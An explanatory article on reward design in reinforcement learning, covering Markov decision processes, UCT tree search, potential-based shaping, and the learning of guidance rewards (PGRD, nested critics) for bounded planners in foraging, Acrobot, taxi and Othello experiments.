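# Learning aligned reward functions for individual agents

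## Rewards, simulators and tree search

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a program or a robot, learns to choose actions that earn a high total of some numerical reward. The agent's designer supplies the reward function, which turns events into numbers. Rewarding exactly what the designer wants, such as points in a game or parcels delivered, is natural but often a poor choice. An agent that can plan only a few steps ahead, or that shares its task with other agents, may do better by the designer's own measure when it works from a different reward. Sometimes the designer cannot write the goal down and has to infer a reward from how people behave. Researchers have methods for learning or inferring rewards in all these situations, and many of them depend on a simulator, a program that lets the user choose a state and returns what would follow from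 any action.

### Markov decision processes

The standard description of an agent's task is the Markov decision process. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The state must contain everything that affects what happens next, so that the agent gains nothing by remembering how it got there.

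For example, a robot might move along a corridor of six cells, numbered 1 to 6 from left to right, with a delivery desk in cell 6. The state is the robot's cell. The actions are left and right, and a move left from cell 1 leaves the robot where it is. Every move succeeds on a dry floor, but on a wet floor the transition rule might give each move a 0.9 chance of success and a 0.1 chance of leaving the robot in place. The robot earns a reward of 1 for the move that reaches the desk, where the task ends, and 0 for every other move. A policy is a rule for picking an action in each state, such as "always go right".

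The discounted return is the sum of the rewards, with later ones counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … With γ = 0.9 and a dry floor, a robot that starts in cell 1 and always goes right earns its reward on the fifth move, for a return of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. From cell 2, going straight to the desk returns about 0.73, and stepping left before turning round returns about 0.59. The value of a state under a given policy is the expected return from that state, and an optimal policy has the highest value from every state.

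If the designer has the exact transition rule and rewards, classical algorithms find an optimal policy for a task like this one. Value iteration, for example, starts with a guess at the value of each action in each state and repeatedly revises all the guesses. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. However, a pass has to visit every state, which is easy with six cells but infeasible with the positions of a board game or the traffic on a street. In tasks that large, the agent has to settle for a policy that is less than optimal.

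### What a reward is for

A reward function has two uses, which Liu, Singh and colleagues (2014) call evaluation and guidance in *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents*. In evaluation, it ranks policies by how good their behaviour is for the designer. In guidance, the agent plans or learns with it, so it determines what the agent does. Most work in the field uses one function for both. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) asked whether an agent's goals should be the same as its designer's, and noted that researchers seldom raise the question. The objective reward is the function that scores outcomes by the designer's goal, and the guidance reward, which many papers call the internal reward, is the one the agent plans or learns with.

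Separating the guidance reward from the objective reward should gain nothing for an agent with unlimited computing power and correct knowledge, because it can find the best behaviour from the objective reward alone. A bounded agent cannot compute the best behaviour because its planning, memory or knowledge is limited, so the guidance reward works more like a set of hints. For example, a short-sighted robot may reach the desk if it gets a small bonus for entering cells it has not visited lately, even though the bonus is worth nothing to the designer. Liu and colleagues point out that if the designer searches a set of reward functions that includes the objective reward, the best member of the set can never do worse than the objective reward. However, the search takes computation, some of which the agent could have used for planning.

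This gap between goal and guidance arises in three problems. In one, called the optimal reward problem, the designer knows the goal but the agent is bounded. For example, a video game keeps score, but the agent cannot look far enough ahead to see how to score. The designer then wants the guidance reward that makes this particular agent do best on the objective reward. That guidance reward depends on the agent as much as on the game, so one that helps a planner that looks three steps ahead may be useless to a planner that looks ten steps ahead.

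In another case, a team shares the goal. Suppose two robots are working to raise the total number of parcels they deliver. Usually, each robot receives that total as its own reward, but the total goes up whether or not that particular robot helped. Working out how much each robot contributed is called credit assignment. Each robot is also part of the other's environment, and its behaviour keeps changing as it learns. In the teams that Liu and colleagues studied, the agents could not communicate, so any division of labour had to come from what each agent learned for itself. Giving each agent a separate reward is one way to encourage them to divide the work.

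And sometimes nobody can state the goal. Few people could write a formula for considerate driving, though many could demonstrate it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, typically from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. Preference elicitation gets at the same thing by asking an expert questions. (A designer can also skip the reward and train the agent to copy the expert's actions directly.)

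### Access to the environment

How hard these problems are depends a good deal on what the agent or its designer can do with the environment. A simulator that can be reset to a saved state gives them the most options. To compare two actions, the agent saves the current state, tries one action, returns to the saved state and tries the other. It can then see what would have happened had it acted differently, with all else the same.

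*Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (Yin, Thiagarajan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes simulators with random access, where the agent can query any state, from those with local access, where it can return only to states it has already seen. Random access is harder to use in practice than in theory, because the agent would need to know which positions and velocities of a robot arm are physically possible, or which images are genuine frames of a video game. Local access only requires saved copies of the simulator. With local access, several learning agents easily solved Deep Sea, a benchmark whose reward is very hard to find by chance, when they could restart from states whose value they were unsure of. They earned no reward without those restarts.

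Resets do not make every learning problem tractable, though. In *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) studied a learner that must find a policy nearly as good as the best in a fixed set, in an environment with very many states. They proved that without further assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee this from a manageable number of samples, even with a local simulator and an optimal policy in the set. They did find an efficient method for environments where a few hidden states generate all the observations, but it needs both local resets and a supply of starting states that covers the environment well.

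A robot in a kitchen normally has to learn from live experience, without resets. It acts, observes one outcome and continues from there. It never learns what a different action would have done at that moment, and to collect more data about an unfamiliar situation it has to find its way back there. Exploring also takes actions that the robot could have used to do what already works.

An agent that learns from a fixed set of recordings cannot act while it learns. It may come to prefer actions that nobody in the recordings took, and those actions lead to states that the recordings do not cover. This mismatch is one form of covariate shift. The agent cannot test its guesses about such states before deployment.

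A learned model partly solves both difficulties. The agent estimates the transition rule from its own experience or from recordings, then uses the estimate as a simulator that it can reset as often as needed. Chen and colleagues describe the usual procedure as planning in the learned model as if it were accurate. Any error in the model therefore carries over into the plan. In theory, for processes with finitely many states and no generalisation between them, methods of this type can learn from as few samples as any method could, whether the data come from a simulator, live experience or recordings. Because this result covers only tables of states, it gives limited assurance about a neural network fitted to street traffic.

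Tree search is more demanding than most methods because, as Yin and colleagues note, it normally needs the simulator while the agent is acting as well as during training. An agent that has learned a policy in simulation can act without the simulator, but a tree-search agent still needs it or a learned model in its place.

### UCT

Tree search plans by simulating many sequences of actions from the current state and averaging their rewards. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the depth of the tree, so the algorithm has to select which ones to try. *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006) introduced the selection method that most later work builds on, called UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees). UCT treats each choice in the tree as a gambler's choice among slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to divide a limited number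 of plays between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that have rarely been played.

Each simulation starts from the agent's current state. At every state along the way, UCT picks the action with the highest score:

mean return + c × √(log n(s) / n(s,a))

The mean return is the average discounted return of the earlier simulations that took action a in state s. n(s) is the number of times simulations have passed through the state, and n(s,a) is the number of times they took that action there. The full algorithm keeps separate statistics for each depth in the tree. The constant c sets how much weight goes to exploring. An untried action would cause a division by zero, so implementations usually try every action once before applying the formula.

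The simulator supplies the next state and the reward, and the simulation continues until the task ends or it reaches the planning depth, the number of steps ahead that the agent looks. UCT then works back along the path, updating the mean return and visit count of each action. When the agent reaches the simulation limit, it chooses the action at the root with the highest mean return, ignoring the exploration term. It takes that action in the real environment and starts a new search from the resulting state.

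Suppose c is 0.5 and a state has two actions, A and B. Simulations have tried A three times, with a mean return of 0.4, and B once, with a return of 0.3. The state has four visits, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. A scores 0.4 + 0.5 × √(1.39/3), or about 0.74. B scores 0.3 + 0.5 × √1.39, or about 0.89, so UCT tries B next despite its lower average. If B returns 0.3 again, the scores become about 0.77 for A and 0.75 for B, and the search goes back to A.

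Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, for a fixed planning depth, UCT's chance of picking the wrong action at the root falls to zero as the number of simulations grows. They also ran UCT on artificial two-player games with random move values. The number of simulations it needed grew roughly as the square root of the number of possible lines of play, which is far fewer than trying every line but still exponential in the depth.

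A real agent stops searching long before the guarantee applies. If the robot starts again from cell 1 with a planning depth of three, it has eight possible sequences of moves. None gets past cell 4, so all of them return zero. Going right then looks no better than bumping into the wall, and more simulations do not help because no reward is within reach. At depth five, one sequence in 32 reaches the desk. If the corridor were longer and the desk 20 moves away, a search to depth 20 would face more than a million sequences, only one of which would reach the desk. While all the averages are zero, the UCT score favours whichever action has been tried less, so the search spreads its simulations evenly. A hundred simulations would have about one chance in ten thousand of reaching the desk. *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Guo, Singh and colleagues, 2016) compares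 search under sparse rewards to looking for a needle in a haystack.

### Potential-based shaping

An obvious remedy is to add reward along the way, but careless additions can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recalls an experiment from the 1990s in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of bonus that avoids this. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The agent loses on the way down whatever it gained by moving to a higher potential, so circling earns no net bonus and the optimal policy stays the same. They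 also proved that any other added reward can change the optimal policy in some environment.

For a bounded agent this guarantee may not matter, because it protects a policy that the agent was never going to find. A good potential can still help. If Φ in the corridor equals the best achievable value of each cell, a step right from cell 2 earns 0 and a step left earns about −0.14, and a robot that looks one move ahead walks straight to the desk. But choosing that potential requires solving the task first. For some planners, even the best potential can't correct every error. In 2011 Sorg, Singh and Lewis showed in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* that the bonuses along any simulated path cancel, except for a term at the start and a term at the end. Shaping is therefore equivalent to adding an estimate of future reward to the last state the search reaches.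 A planner that computes everything exactly and is limited only in depth needs no other help. UCT also makes errors higher in the tree, because it works from a finite sample and its averages include bad moves from early simulations. Shaping gives the same correction to any two paths that start and end in the same states, however much they differ in between.

They tested the difference in small mazes with pits, giving UCT 100 simulations per move. Agents that learned an unrestricted guidance reward came close to optimal behaviour at every planning depth tried, from 1 to 15. Agents that could learn only a potential did worse, and their performance was lower at depth 15 than at depth 5.

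## A foraging agent that learns its own reward

The simplest way to find a good guidance reward is to try many candidates and keep the one with which the agent earns the most objective reward. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) formalized this search as the optimal reward problem in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) presented policy gradient for reward design (PGRD), an algorithm that lets an agent improve its own guidance reward while it works. They tested it mainly on a simulated bird that hunts for worms.

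### The optimal reward problem

Suppose a designer has an environment M, an agent A, an objective reward and a set 𝓡 of candidate guidance rewards. Running the agent with a guidance reward R produces a history h, the sequence of everything the agent observes and does. The objective return U(h) adds up or averages the objective reward over that history. Chance affects what happens, so the designer compares expected values. The optimal guidance reward R* is the candidate with the highest one:

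R* = arg max over R in 𝓡 of E[U(h)], where h comes from running A with R in M

R does not appear in U, so a candidate reward function can raise the return only by changing what the agent does. The agent and the designer may also total their rewards differently. For instance, the bird discounts later rewards when it plans, while its designer measures the average number of worms per step.

Singh and colleagues thought of evolution as the designer, and their objective is an animal's fitness, averaged over the environments it might be born into. Sorg (2011), in the doctoral thesis *The Optimal Reward Problem*, points out that a single environment also covers this case if a random draw at the start decides which world the agent is in.

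Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions on an agent in a six-by-six grid, with boxes in two of the corners, to see what an optimal reward might look like. A closed box held food, which escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. Fitness was the number of meals. The best reward function they found rewarded the agent for opening boxes as well as for eating. In a second version, no food appeared during the first half of the agent's 20,000-step life. The best reward function still encouraged opening boxes, so the agent spent the first half learning to reach and open them, and could eat as soon as food arrived. This kind of search needs a simulator that can restart the agent's life, because each candidate must be tested over many whole lives before its average fitness is reliable.

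By this definition, R* cannot do worse than the objective reward if the objective reward is among the candidates. An approximate search may still return a worse reward. The guarantee also doesn't account for the computation the search requires, which *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) takes into account.

An unbounded agent gains nothing from R*, because the objective reward already leads it to the best behaviour possible in M. Sorg and colleagues offered this as a conjecture in 2010, and Sorg's thesis later derived it by defining an unbounded agent as the best of all possible rules for choosing actions from past observations.

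They also measured how the benefit depends on planning depth, using an early version of the foraging world. The bird lives in a three-by-three grid. Walls separate the rows, so it can change rows only in the left-hand column. A worm lies at the right-hand end of one row, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the right-hand end of another row. The bird can always see the worm, but it moves at random when the worm is more steps away than it can plan ahead.

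The candidate rewards combined the objective reward with a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently in its current state. At planning depth 0, the bird acted randomly whatever its reward. At depth 8 and beyond, its plans always reached the next meal, and no candidate beat the objective reward. At depths in between, the bonus helped a great deal, and at some of them it helped at least as much as planning two steps further ahead.

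### A reward fitted to one agent

Bratman and colleagues note that the optimal reward depends on the agent. A reward that makes up for one agent's limits is therefore not guaranteed to help a more capable agent, and may hold it back.

One of Sorg's experiments shows how far a fitted reward can depart from the designer's goal. The agent lives in a grid with an endless supply of worms in one corner and fish in another. Eating a worm earns an objective reward of 0.04 and eating a fish earns 1. To get a fish, the agent has to pick up a worm and carry it across the grid without eating it. The agent uses Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error, and it takes about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. Sorg searched for the best guidance reward for each of several lifetimes, from 1,000 to 50,000 steps.

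For lives of between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best guidance reward gave the agent a high reward for eating worms and a large penalty for eating fish, which reverses the designer's preference. The agent had time to learn to fish, but too little time left for the learning to be worthwhile. For lives of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward favoured fish and penalised worms. Agents that used the objective reward, even with the most helpful constant added, learned more slowly and switched to fish only when lives reached about 40,000 steps.

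An agent with the reward for a 25,000-step life kept collecting 0.04 a step, while an agent with the reward for a 26,000-step life learned to fish and overtook it. Greater ability would only make the first agent better at avoiding fish, which the designer most wants it to eat. Even a perfect planner with the first reward would do no better in the long run. It would never fish, because that reward penalizes eating a fish more than any other action.

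The best reward can also change while a single agent is learning. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) recomputes the reward for the learner's current policy. In one example, the learner starts by choosing actions at random. The first reward penalises only the worst action and treats all the others as equally good. Once the learner has stopped choosing that action, the next reward penalises the second worst as well.

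Some guarantees still hold when the agent changes slightly. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers an agent that nearly maximises the designed reward but behaves somewhat randomly. Under certain conditions on the design, the randomness reduces the designer's return by a fraction at most proportional to τ/b, where τ measures the randomness and b is the gap between the best policies under the designed reward and the next best. A designer can therefore protect against small lapses by making the intended behaviour earn clearly more designed reward than any alternative. But the bound assumes that the agent plans perfectly apart from this randomness, so it doesn't cover a reward tuned to a short-sighted agent.

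### Passing the gradient through the planner

Trying out thousands of rewards takes thousands of lives, and a real agent gets only one. PGRD instead makes small changes to the reward within a single life. The guidance reward is a weighted sum of features:

R(o, a) = θ₁φ₁(o, a) + θ₂φ₂(o, a) + …

Here o is what the agent observes and a is an action. Each feature φ is a number, such as a measure of how long ago the agent last visited a square, and the agent learns the weights θ. Features may depend on the agent's memory, which stays fixed while it plans.

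The agent plans by working through every possible sequence of actions to depth d. Its model T gives the probability of each next observation o′, and may be wrong. The score of an action is its reward plus the discounted score of the best action that could follow:

Q(o, a, 0) = R(o, a)

Q(o, a, d) = R(o, a) + γ × Σ T(o′ | o, a) × max over b of Q(o′, b, d − 1)

The sum runs over all possible next observations. The agent then chooses at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely. This rule, called softmax, gives action a the probability

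μ(a) = exp(τQ(a)) / Σ exp(τQ(b))

where the sum runs over all the actions b. Sorg and colleagues call τ the temperature. In their formula a higher temperature makes the agent favour the best-scoring action more strongly, the reverse of the usual convention.

Once the model and the depth are fixed, planning is a long formula that turns reward weights into action probabilities. The agent can therefore treat the reward weights as parameters of its policy and adjust them by gradient ascent, moving each weight in the direction that raises the objective return. This requires computing how the return changes with the action probabilities and how those probabilities change with the weights.

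The first comes from experience. Suppose the agent makes a single choice, and action a earns an objective reward r(a). The expected reward is Σ μ(a)r(a), so its gradient is Σ r(a)∇μ(a), where ∇ is the rate of change with respect to each weight. This equals the average of r(a) × ∇μ(a)/μ(a) over the actions the agent takes. After each action, the agent can multiply its reward by ∇μ(a)/μ(a) and move the weights by a small multiple of the result, which on average moves them in the direction that increases the expected reward. The agent does not need to know what a different action would have earned, so it does not need to reset the environment.

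The second comes from the planner. Differentiating the softmax formula gives

∇μ(a)/μ(a) = τ × [∇Q(a) − Σ μ(b)∇Q(b)]

The sum is the average of ∇Q over all the actions, weighted by how likely the agent is to take each one. The remaining task is to find ∇Q, and the agent can do that with a recursion much like the one it uses for planning:

∇Q(o, a, 0) = φ(o, a)

∇Q(o, a, d) = φ(o, a) + γ × Σ T(o′ | o, a) × ∇Q(o′, b*, d − 1)

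Here b* is the best-scoring action after o′ at depth d − 1. The maximum in the planning formula can be differentiated when there is no tie, because a small enough change in the weights leaves the same action in first place. If actions tie exactly, the gradient may not exist, but picking any of the tied actions still gives a usable direction (a subgradient). Sorg and colleagues adapted this recursion from work by Gergely Neu and Csaba Szepesvári on inferring rewards from behaviour.

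With a reward of this form, each component of ∇Q is the discounted sum of one feature's values, as the model predicts them along the agent's plan. Suppose a feature has the value 0.8 for an action now and 0.5 for the best action that follows, and γ is 0.95. At depth 1, its component of the gradient is 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.5, or 1.275. The agent can compute the gradients in the same pass as the scores.

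Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them, so PGRD keeps a fading record z of recent actions. After each step, it updates the record and then the weights:

z ← βz + ∇μ(a)/μ(a)

θ ← θ + α(rz − λθ)

Here r is the objective reward just received and α is the step size. A β close to 1 gives credit to actions further back, and λ shrinks the weights towards zero so that they cannot grow without limit.

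For example, take an agent with a planning depth of 0 and one bonus feature, worth 0.2 for the first of two actions and 0.8 for the second. The temperature and step size are both 1, λ is 0, and the weight and the record both start at 0. The two actions have equal scores, so the agent takes each with probability 0.50 and the average feature is 0.5. Suppose the agent takes the second action and receives an objective reward of 1. The update is 1 × (0.8 − 0.5), which raises the weight from 0 to 0.3. The scores become 0.06 and 0.24, and the probability of the second action rises to about 0.545.

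If the objective reward had been 0, the weight would not have changed. This is a weakness when rewards are rare, because the agent learns nothing about its guidance reward until it first reaches the goal. Sorg describes exploration under PGRD as effectively random when the goal is initially beyond the planning depth.

At depth 0 the planner does not use the model, and PGRD becomes OLPOMDP, which Peter Bartlett and Jonathan Baxter published in 2000 as a method for learning a policy directly. Comparing depth 0 with greater depths therefore shows whether planning helps.

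Sorg and colleagues proved that PGRD converges under certain conditions. The model and the planning depth must not change. For any setting of the weights, the agent's long-run behaviour must not depend on where it started. The agent must not land exactly on a point where the policy has no gradient, and λ must be greater than zero. The step sizes must shrink over time, slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, as with 1/t. The weights then settle where the estimated gradient balances the pull towards zero. This point is typically near a local optimum, so a much better reward may exist elsewhere. The experiments below used a constant step size and set λ to zero, and in some of them the model changed as the agent learned, so the theorem does not apply to their results.

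### Foraging and Acrobot

For the PGRD experiments, Sorg and colleagues made one in ten of the bird's moves fail and send it in a random direction. The next worm was never more than six moves away, so a planning depth of 6 was enough to reach it. (The designer's reward also came one step earlier than in the previous version, and the planner counted the immediate reward as depth 0.) If no moves failed, a perfect forager would eat about 0.16 worms per step, since reaching the next worm takes five or six moves and eating it takes one more.

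The first experiment compared birds with planning depths from 0 to 6. The birds could see the whole world and learned an accurate model of it by counting what followed each action. They all started with the objective reward as their guidance reward, which some then adapted with PGRD and others kept fixed. The researchers picked the best step size and value of β for each depth, and averaged the results of 130 runs of 5,000 steps.

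The birds that planned six steps ahead performed optimally with a fixed reward. Their model became accurate after about 1,500 steps, and PGRD could not improve their performance. At every smaller depth, birds that adapted their reward did significantly better than those with a fixed reward. Both groups improved their models in the same way, so better models cannot explain the difference. Performance also rose with planning depth, whether or not the reward adapted.

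The researchers tried two forms of guidance reward. One was a table with an entry for each combination of observation and action, 324 in all. The other had only a few features: the objective reward, a constant, and bonuses for squares that the bird had not visited recently and actions that it had not tried there recently. With the table, birds at every depth approached the best possible performance. With the shorter reward, birds with depths of 3, 4 or 5 approached it sooner, but birds with smaller depths never did. The layout of the grid probably explains why a depth of at least 3 was needed. From the end of a row, the nearest square in another row is three moves away, so a bird that plans only two steps ahead cannot consider the bonus for visiting it.

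Few real tasks are small enough for a table, so Sorg and colleagues also tried Acrobot, a standard test problem with continuous states. Acrobot is a two-link arm that hangs from a fixed shoulder joint. The agent can apply force only at the elbow, and must swing the tip to one link's length above the shoulder. When it succeeds, it earns an objective reward of 1 and the arm returns to its starting position.

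The agent had a perfect model of the arm but could not plan far enough ahead to find the best action. Its guidance reward had 13 features, including the objective reward and the height of the tip. The researchers averaged 80 runs of 50,000 steps each. The agent that planned six steps ahead and adapted its reward did best, followed by the one that adapted its reward without planning. Both beat the agents that kept the objective reward. Even the best agent averaged no more than about one swing to the target height per 400 steps.

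In an earlier test on Acrobot, Sorg and colleagues searched for a good reward for a Q-learning agent instead. The best one they found was roughly the height of the tip minus 0.1. It helped at every resolution of the agent's value estimates except the coarsest, where the agent could not use information about height.

### Wrong models

In both of those PGRD experiments, the model was accurate or soon became so. When the model is wrong, looking further ahead can make a planner's choices worse, but the reward can compensate. Sorg and colleagues proved that if the reward is flexible enough, a planner with any model can follow any policy that PGRD could learn without planning.

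The proof works backwards from the behaviour. Pick any table of scores C(o, a) that would make the agent behave as desired, and set the reward to

R(o, a) = C(o, a) − γ × Σ T(o′ | o, a) × max over b of C(o′, b)

The second term is what the planner will add for the future if it uses C. Moving it to the other side gives

C(o, a) = R(o, a) + γ × Σ T(o′ | o, a) × max over b of C(o′, b)

An infinitely deep planner's scores must satisfy this equation, which has only one solution when γ is below 1, so the scores equal C. The argument does not require T to be correct. Since C was arbitrary, it can be chosen so that softmax produces any policy based on the current observation, or comes as close as desired to one that never chooses at random. The researchers proved the theorem for infinite planning and called the extension to limited depths straightforward.

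Suppose the bird is at the end of the top row, the worm is at the end of the middle row, and the bird's model leaves out the walls. The model predicts that moving down leads straight to the worm, but a wall blocks the way, so the bird should go left. Let the desired scores be 0.5 for left and 0 for down, with best follow-up scores of 0.6 after left and 0.8 after down. With γ at 0.95, the formula sets the reward for down to 0 − 0.95 × 0.8, or −0.76, and the reward for left to 0.5 − 0.95 × 0.6, or −0.07. When the planner adds 0.76 for the predicted worm, the total for down is 0, compared with 0.5 for left, so it chooses left even though the model is still wrong.

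The theorem proves that such a reward exists, but not that gradient ascent will find it. The theorem also requires a table entry for every observation and action, which is impossible in large tasks. With such a table, the guidance reward is effectively a policy in another form. It depends on the model's particular errors, so replacing the model with a correct one could ruin the agent's behaviour.

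Sorg and colleagues tested the idea by giving the bird a permanent model without the inner walls. Starting from the objective reward led to very poor exploration, so they started each entry in the table at a random value close to zero. Birds at every planning depth eventually reached the best possible performance. However, the wrong model slowed learning more than tenfold, and the experiment ran for 50,000 steps instead of 5,000, even though the world had only nine squares. Deeper planning slowed learning further, and the bird with a depth of 0, which ignored the model, learned fastest. With an expressive reward and a bad enough model, planning only hindered the bird, and the reward had to compensate for it.

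A table over current observations cannot help if the agent needs to remember something. In another experiment, the bird could see the worm only when they were on the same square, but it still built its model as if it saw everything. The model predicted the chance of finding a worm at the end of a row from the share of past visits on which the bird had found one there. It did not take into account that the bird had just looked there and found nothing.

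Among birds that kept the objective reward, those that planned did worse than those that did not. Birds that adapted a reward with bonuses for places they had not visited recently did better at every planning depth. The gain was small at depth 0 and much larger for birds that planned. The bonuses supplied some of the memory that the model lacked. In his thesis, Sorg repeated the test with the table of observations and actions, and the birds did poorly.

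In the earlier foraging study, Sorg and colleagues let the bird plan without any depth limit, again using a model that wrongly assumed the bird could see everything. The bird tended to get stuck checking the same place over and over.

| Agent | Worms eaten per step |
|---|---|
| Unlimited planning, objective reward | 0.0000086 |
| Random actions | 0.0060 |
| Unlimited planning, best reward found | 0.0745 |
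| Planner that keeps track of where the worm could be | 0.1153 |

Over 200,000 steps, a bird that planned with the objective reward ate fewer than two worms on average, while one that moved at random would have eaten about 1,200. The best guidance reward put nearly seven times as much weight on the recency bonus as on eating. The bonus had to be that large to outweigh the model's repeated predictions of food nearby. With this reward, the bird still ate only about two-thirds as much as one that kept proper track of the worm.

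A designer who knows what kind of mistake the model makes may not need a large table. In another test, the bird's location sensor could not distinguish two squares in a dark room. With the objective reward, the bird kept going in and out on the same side because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The researchers gave it a reward that combined a positive reward for eating, a penalty for visiting places where the model's recent predictions had been wrong, and a small bonus for rarely tried actions. Without that bonus, the bird might have avoided everything unfamiliar before it had learned a model.

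The best mix of the three led the bird to walk around the dark room. It raised the bird's intake from 0.0138 to 0.0895 worms per step, close to the 0.0903 that was possible without entering the room. The same weights also worked in a second world, where a fan blew the bird away from the worm, an effect its model could not represent. There, intake rose from 0.0335 to 0.0782 worms per step, compared with 0.0806 for weights chosen for that world. The reward worked in both worlds because the bird was the same and its model failed in a similar way in each.

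## Learned rewards for tree search in Othello and Atari games

A good guidance reward can make up for shallow planning or a wrong model, but finding it takes computing time that the agent could have spent on planning. Bratman and colleagues compared these two uses of computing time in small grid worlds and in the board game Othello. Guo and colleagues later learned rewards for tree search in Atari games, using a neural network as the reward function.

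### Weak and strong mitigation

Bratman and colleagues say that a reward function weakly mitigates an agent's limits if the agent earns more objective reward by planning with it than by planning with the objective reward itself. This definition does not include the computation needed to find the reward function. When Singh and colleagues searched through 54,000 reward functions, for example, that computation did not count against the agent.

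Strong mitigation counts the cost. Suppose the designer can afford a computing time of τ per decision. A conventional agent spends all of it on planning with the objective reward. Another agent plans less and spends the rest on learning a guidance reward. Strong mitigation holds at τ if

best E[U] among reward-learning agents that need at most τ > best E[U] among conventional agents that need at most τ

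where U is the objective return, as before. Each side uses whichever planning settings work best within the limit. Weak mitigation alone can still be worth having if the designer goes on using the reward long enough to repay the search.

To test for strong mitigation, Bratman and colleagues built agents with two parts, a design they called nested optimal reward and control. The actor is an ordinary planner, and the critic is a learning agent that chooses the actor's reward function and can change it at every step. (Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, a critic usually estimates value.) The critic's actions are reward functions, its environment consists of the world and the actor, and it learns from the objective reward.

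The critic can't judge a reward function by what happens on the next step, because one reward function may lead a foraging agent down a corridor and another may be in use when the agent reaches the food. The AtEase algorithm therefore uses each candidate for a while before judging it. If the average objective reward under every candidate settles in a finite time, AtEase will, with high probability, perform nearly as well as the best single candidate. The number of steps it needs grows only polynomially with the settling time.

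AtEase needs a short list of candidates. PGRD, the gradient method from the foraging experiments, can also serve as a critic and adjusts the reward weights continuously. Q-learning, a third option, can learn to choose a different reward function in each state.

### Foraging and taxi driving

The smallest test was a foraging world of 15 squares with three corridors. Each corridor ended in food worth 0.01 that never ran out. One corridor also held food worth 1, which reappeared in a different corridor after the agent ate it. The actor examined every sequence of moves to a depth between 3 and 11. Its reward combined the objective reward with terms for squares the actor had not visited recently, actions it had rarely tried and the distance to the better food. AtEase chose among 125 combinations of weights, while PGRD could use any weights.

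With less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision, the designer did better using a nested agent with shallower planning than a conventional agent with deeper planning. With more time, the conventional agent did better, and at depth 11 it behaved optimally. The comparison covered 20,000 steps, including the early ones when the critic was still searching for a good reward.

The researchers then used UCT as the actor in a larger world with pits that sent the agent back to a random square in the top row. They tried planning depths of 5, 15 and 35, with 50 to 1,000 simulations per decision. With an exact model of the world, the nested agents performed better at less than about 8 milliseconds per decision.

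When the agents had to learn the model from their own experience, the nested agents did better at every setting tested. Both kinds of agent took a random action one time in ten, but the learned rewards also encouraged the nested agents to keep exploring, which improved their models faster. Without an exact simulator, a learned reward was therefore useful over a wider range of time limits.

Another version added dark rooms in which the agent could not tell where it was, which made even the supplied model wrong. PGRD helped when the agent had less than about 2 milliseconds per decision with the supplied model, and at every setting with a learned model.

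Learning the model did not always give the nested agent an advantage, though. In a standard test problem, the agent drives a taxi around a 25-square grid, picks up a passenger at one of four places and delivers them to another. The reward is 1 for a correct delivery, −0.5 for a wrong one and −0.05 for every other step. The actor resembled UCT but learned a value function from its simulations instead of building a tree. The critic chose from 36 reward functions, most of which rewarded a particular location of the taxi or the passenger, so the critic was in effect setting subgoals.

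With an exact model, the Q-learning critic learned which subgoal to set in each state, and its agent beat the conventional agents when decisions were limited to less than about 4 milliseconds. AtEase performed poorly because it searched for a single reward function to use in every state. For instance, a reward for being at the pickup point doesn't help once the passenger is in the taxi.

Once the actor had to learn its model, the Q-learning critic did badly too. Bratman and colleagues suggested that this was because the actor kept changing. Q-learning relies on the same action in the same state having the same consequences, on average, over time. Here the critic's action is to set a subgoal, and the consequences depend on how well the actor can pursue it. While the actor's model is poor, even a good subgoal may produce poor results, and the critic may learn to avoid it. The researchers did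 not test this explanation.

### Othello

Othello is a much larger problem, with roughly 10²⁸ positions on the standard eight-by-eight board. Bratman and colleagues used that board and a six-by-six one. Winning a game earned an objective reward of 1, drawing earned half as much and losing earned nothing. A full game can last 60 moves on the standard board, so a 25-move search from the opening does not reach the end of the game.

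Each square had a weight, and the guidance reward after a move was the total weight of the squares with black pieces minus the total weight of those with white pieces. PGRD learned the weights from wins and losses while the agent played. The actor was UCT with one of 20 combinations of search depth (5 to 25 moves) and number of simulations (50 to 500). During its search, it chose moves for both players, assuming each would play to win. The opponent was always a conventional UCT player with a depth of 20 and 100 simulations.

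Each agent played 12 trials of 30,000 games, half of them as black and half as white. At a depth of 25 with 500 simulations, learning the reward made the nested agent take nearly twice as long per decision as a conventional agent with the same settings. But when both had the same amount of time, the nested agent won more often on both boards, despite searching less. Its results also depended less on the depth and number of simulations.

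This is strong mitigation in a game of realistic size, but it was shown against only one opponent. The critic learned from games against the same program used for the evaluation, so some of its weights may exploit that program's patterns of play. The time limit applied to each decision but not to the number of practice games, which a conventional agent does not need.

### A neural network as the reward function

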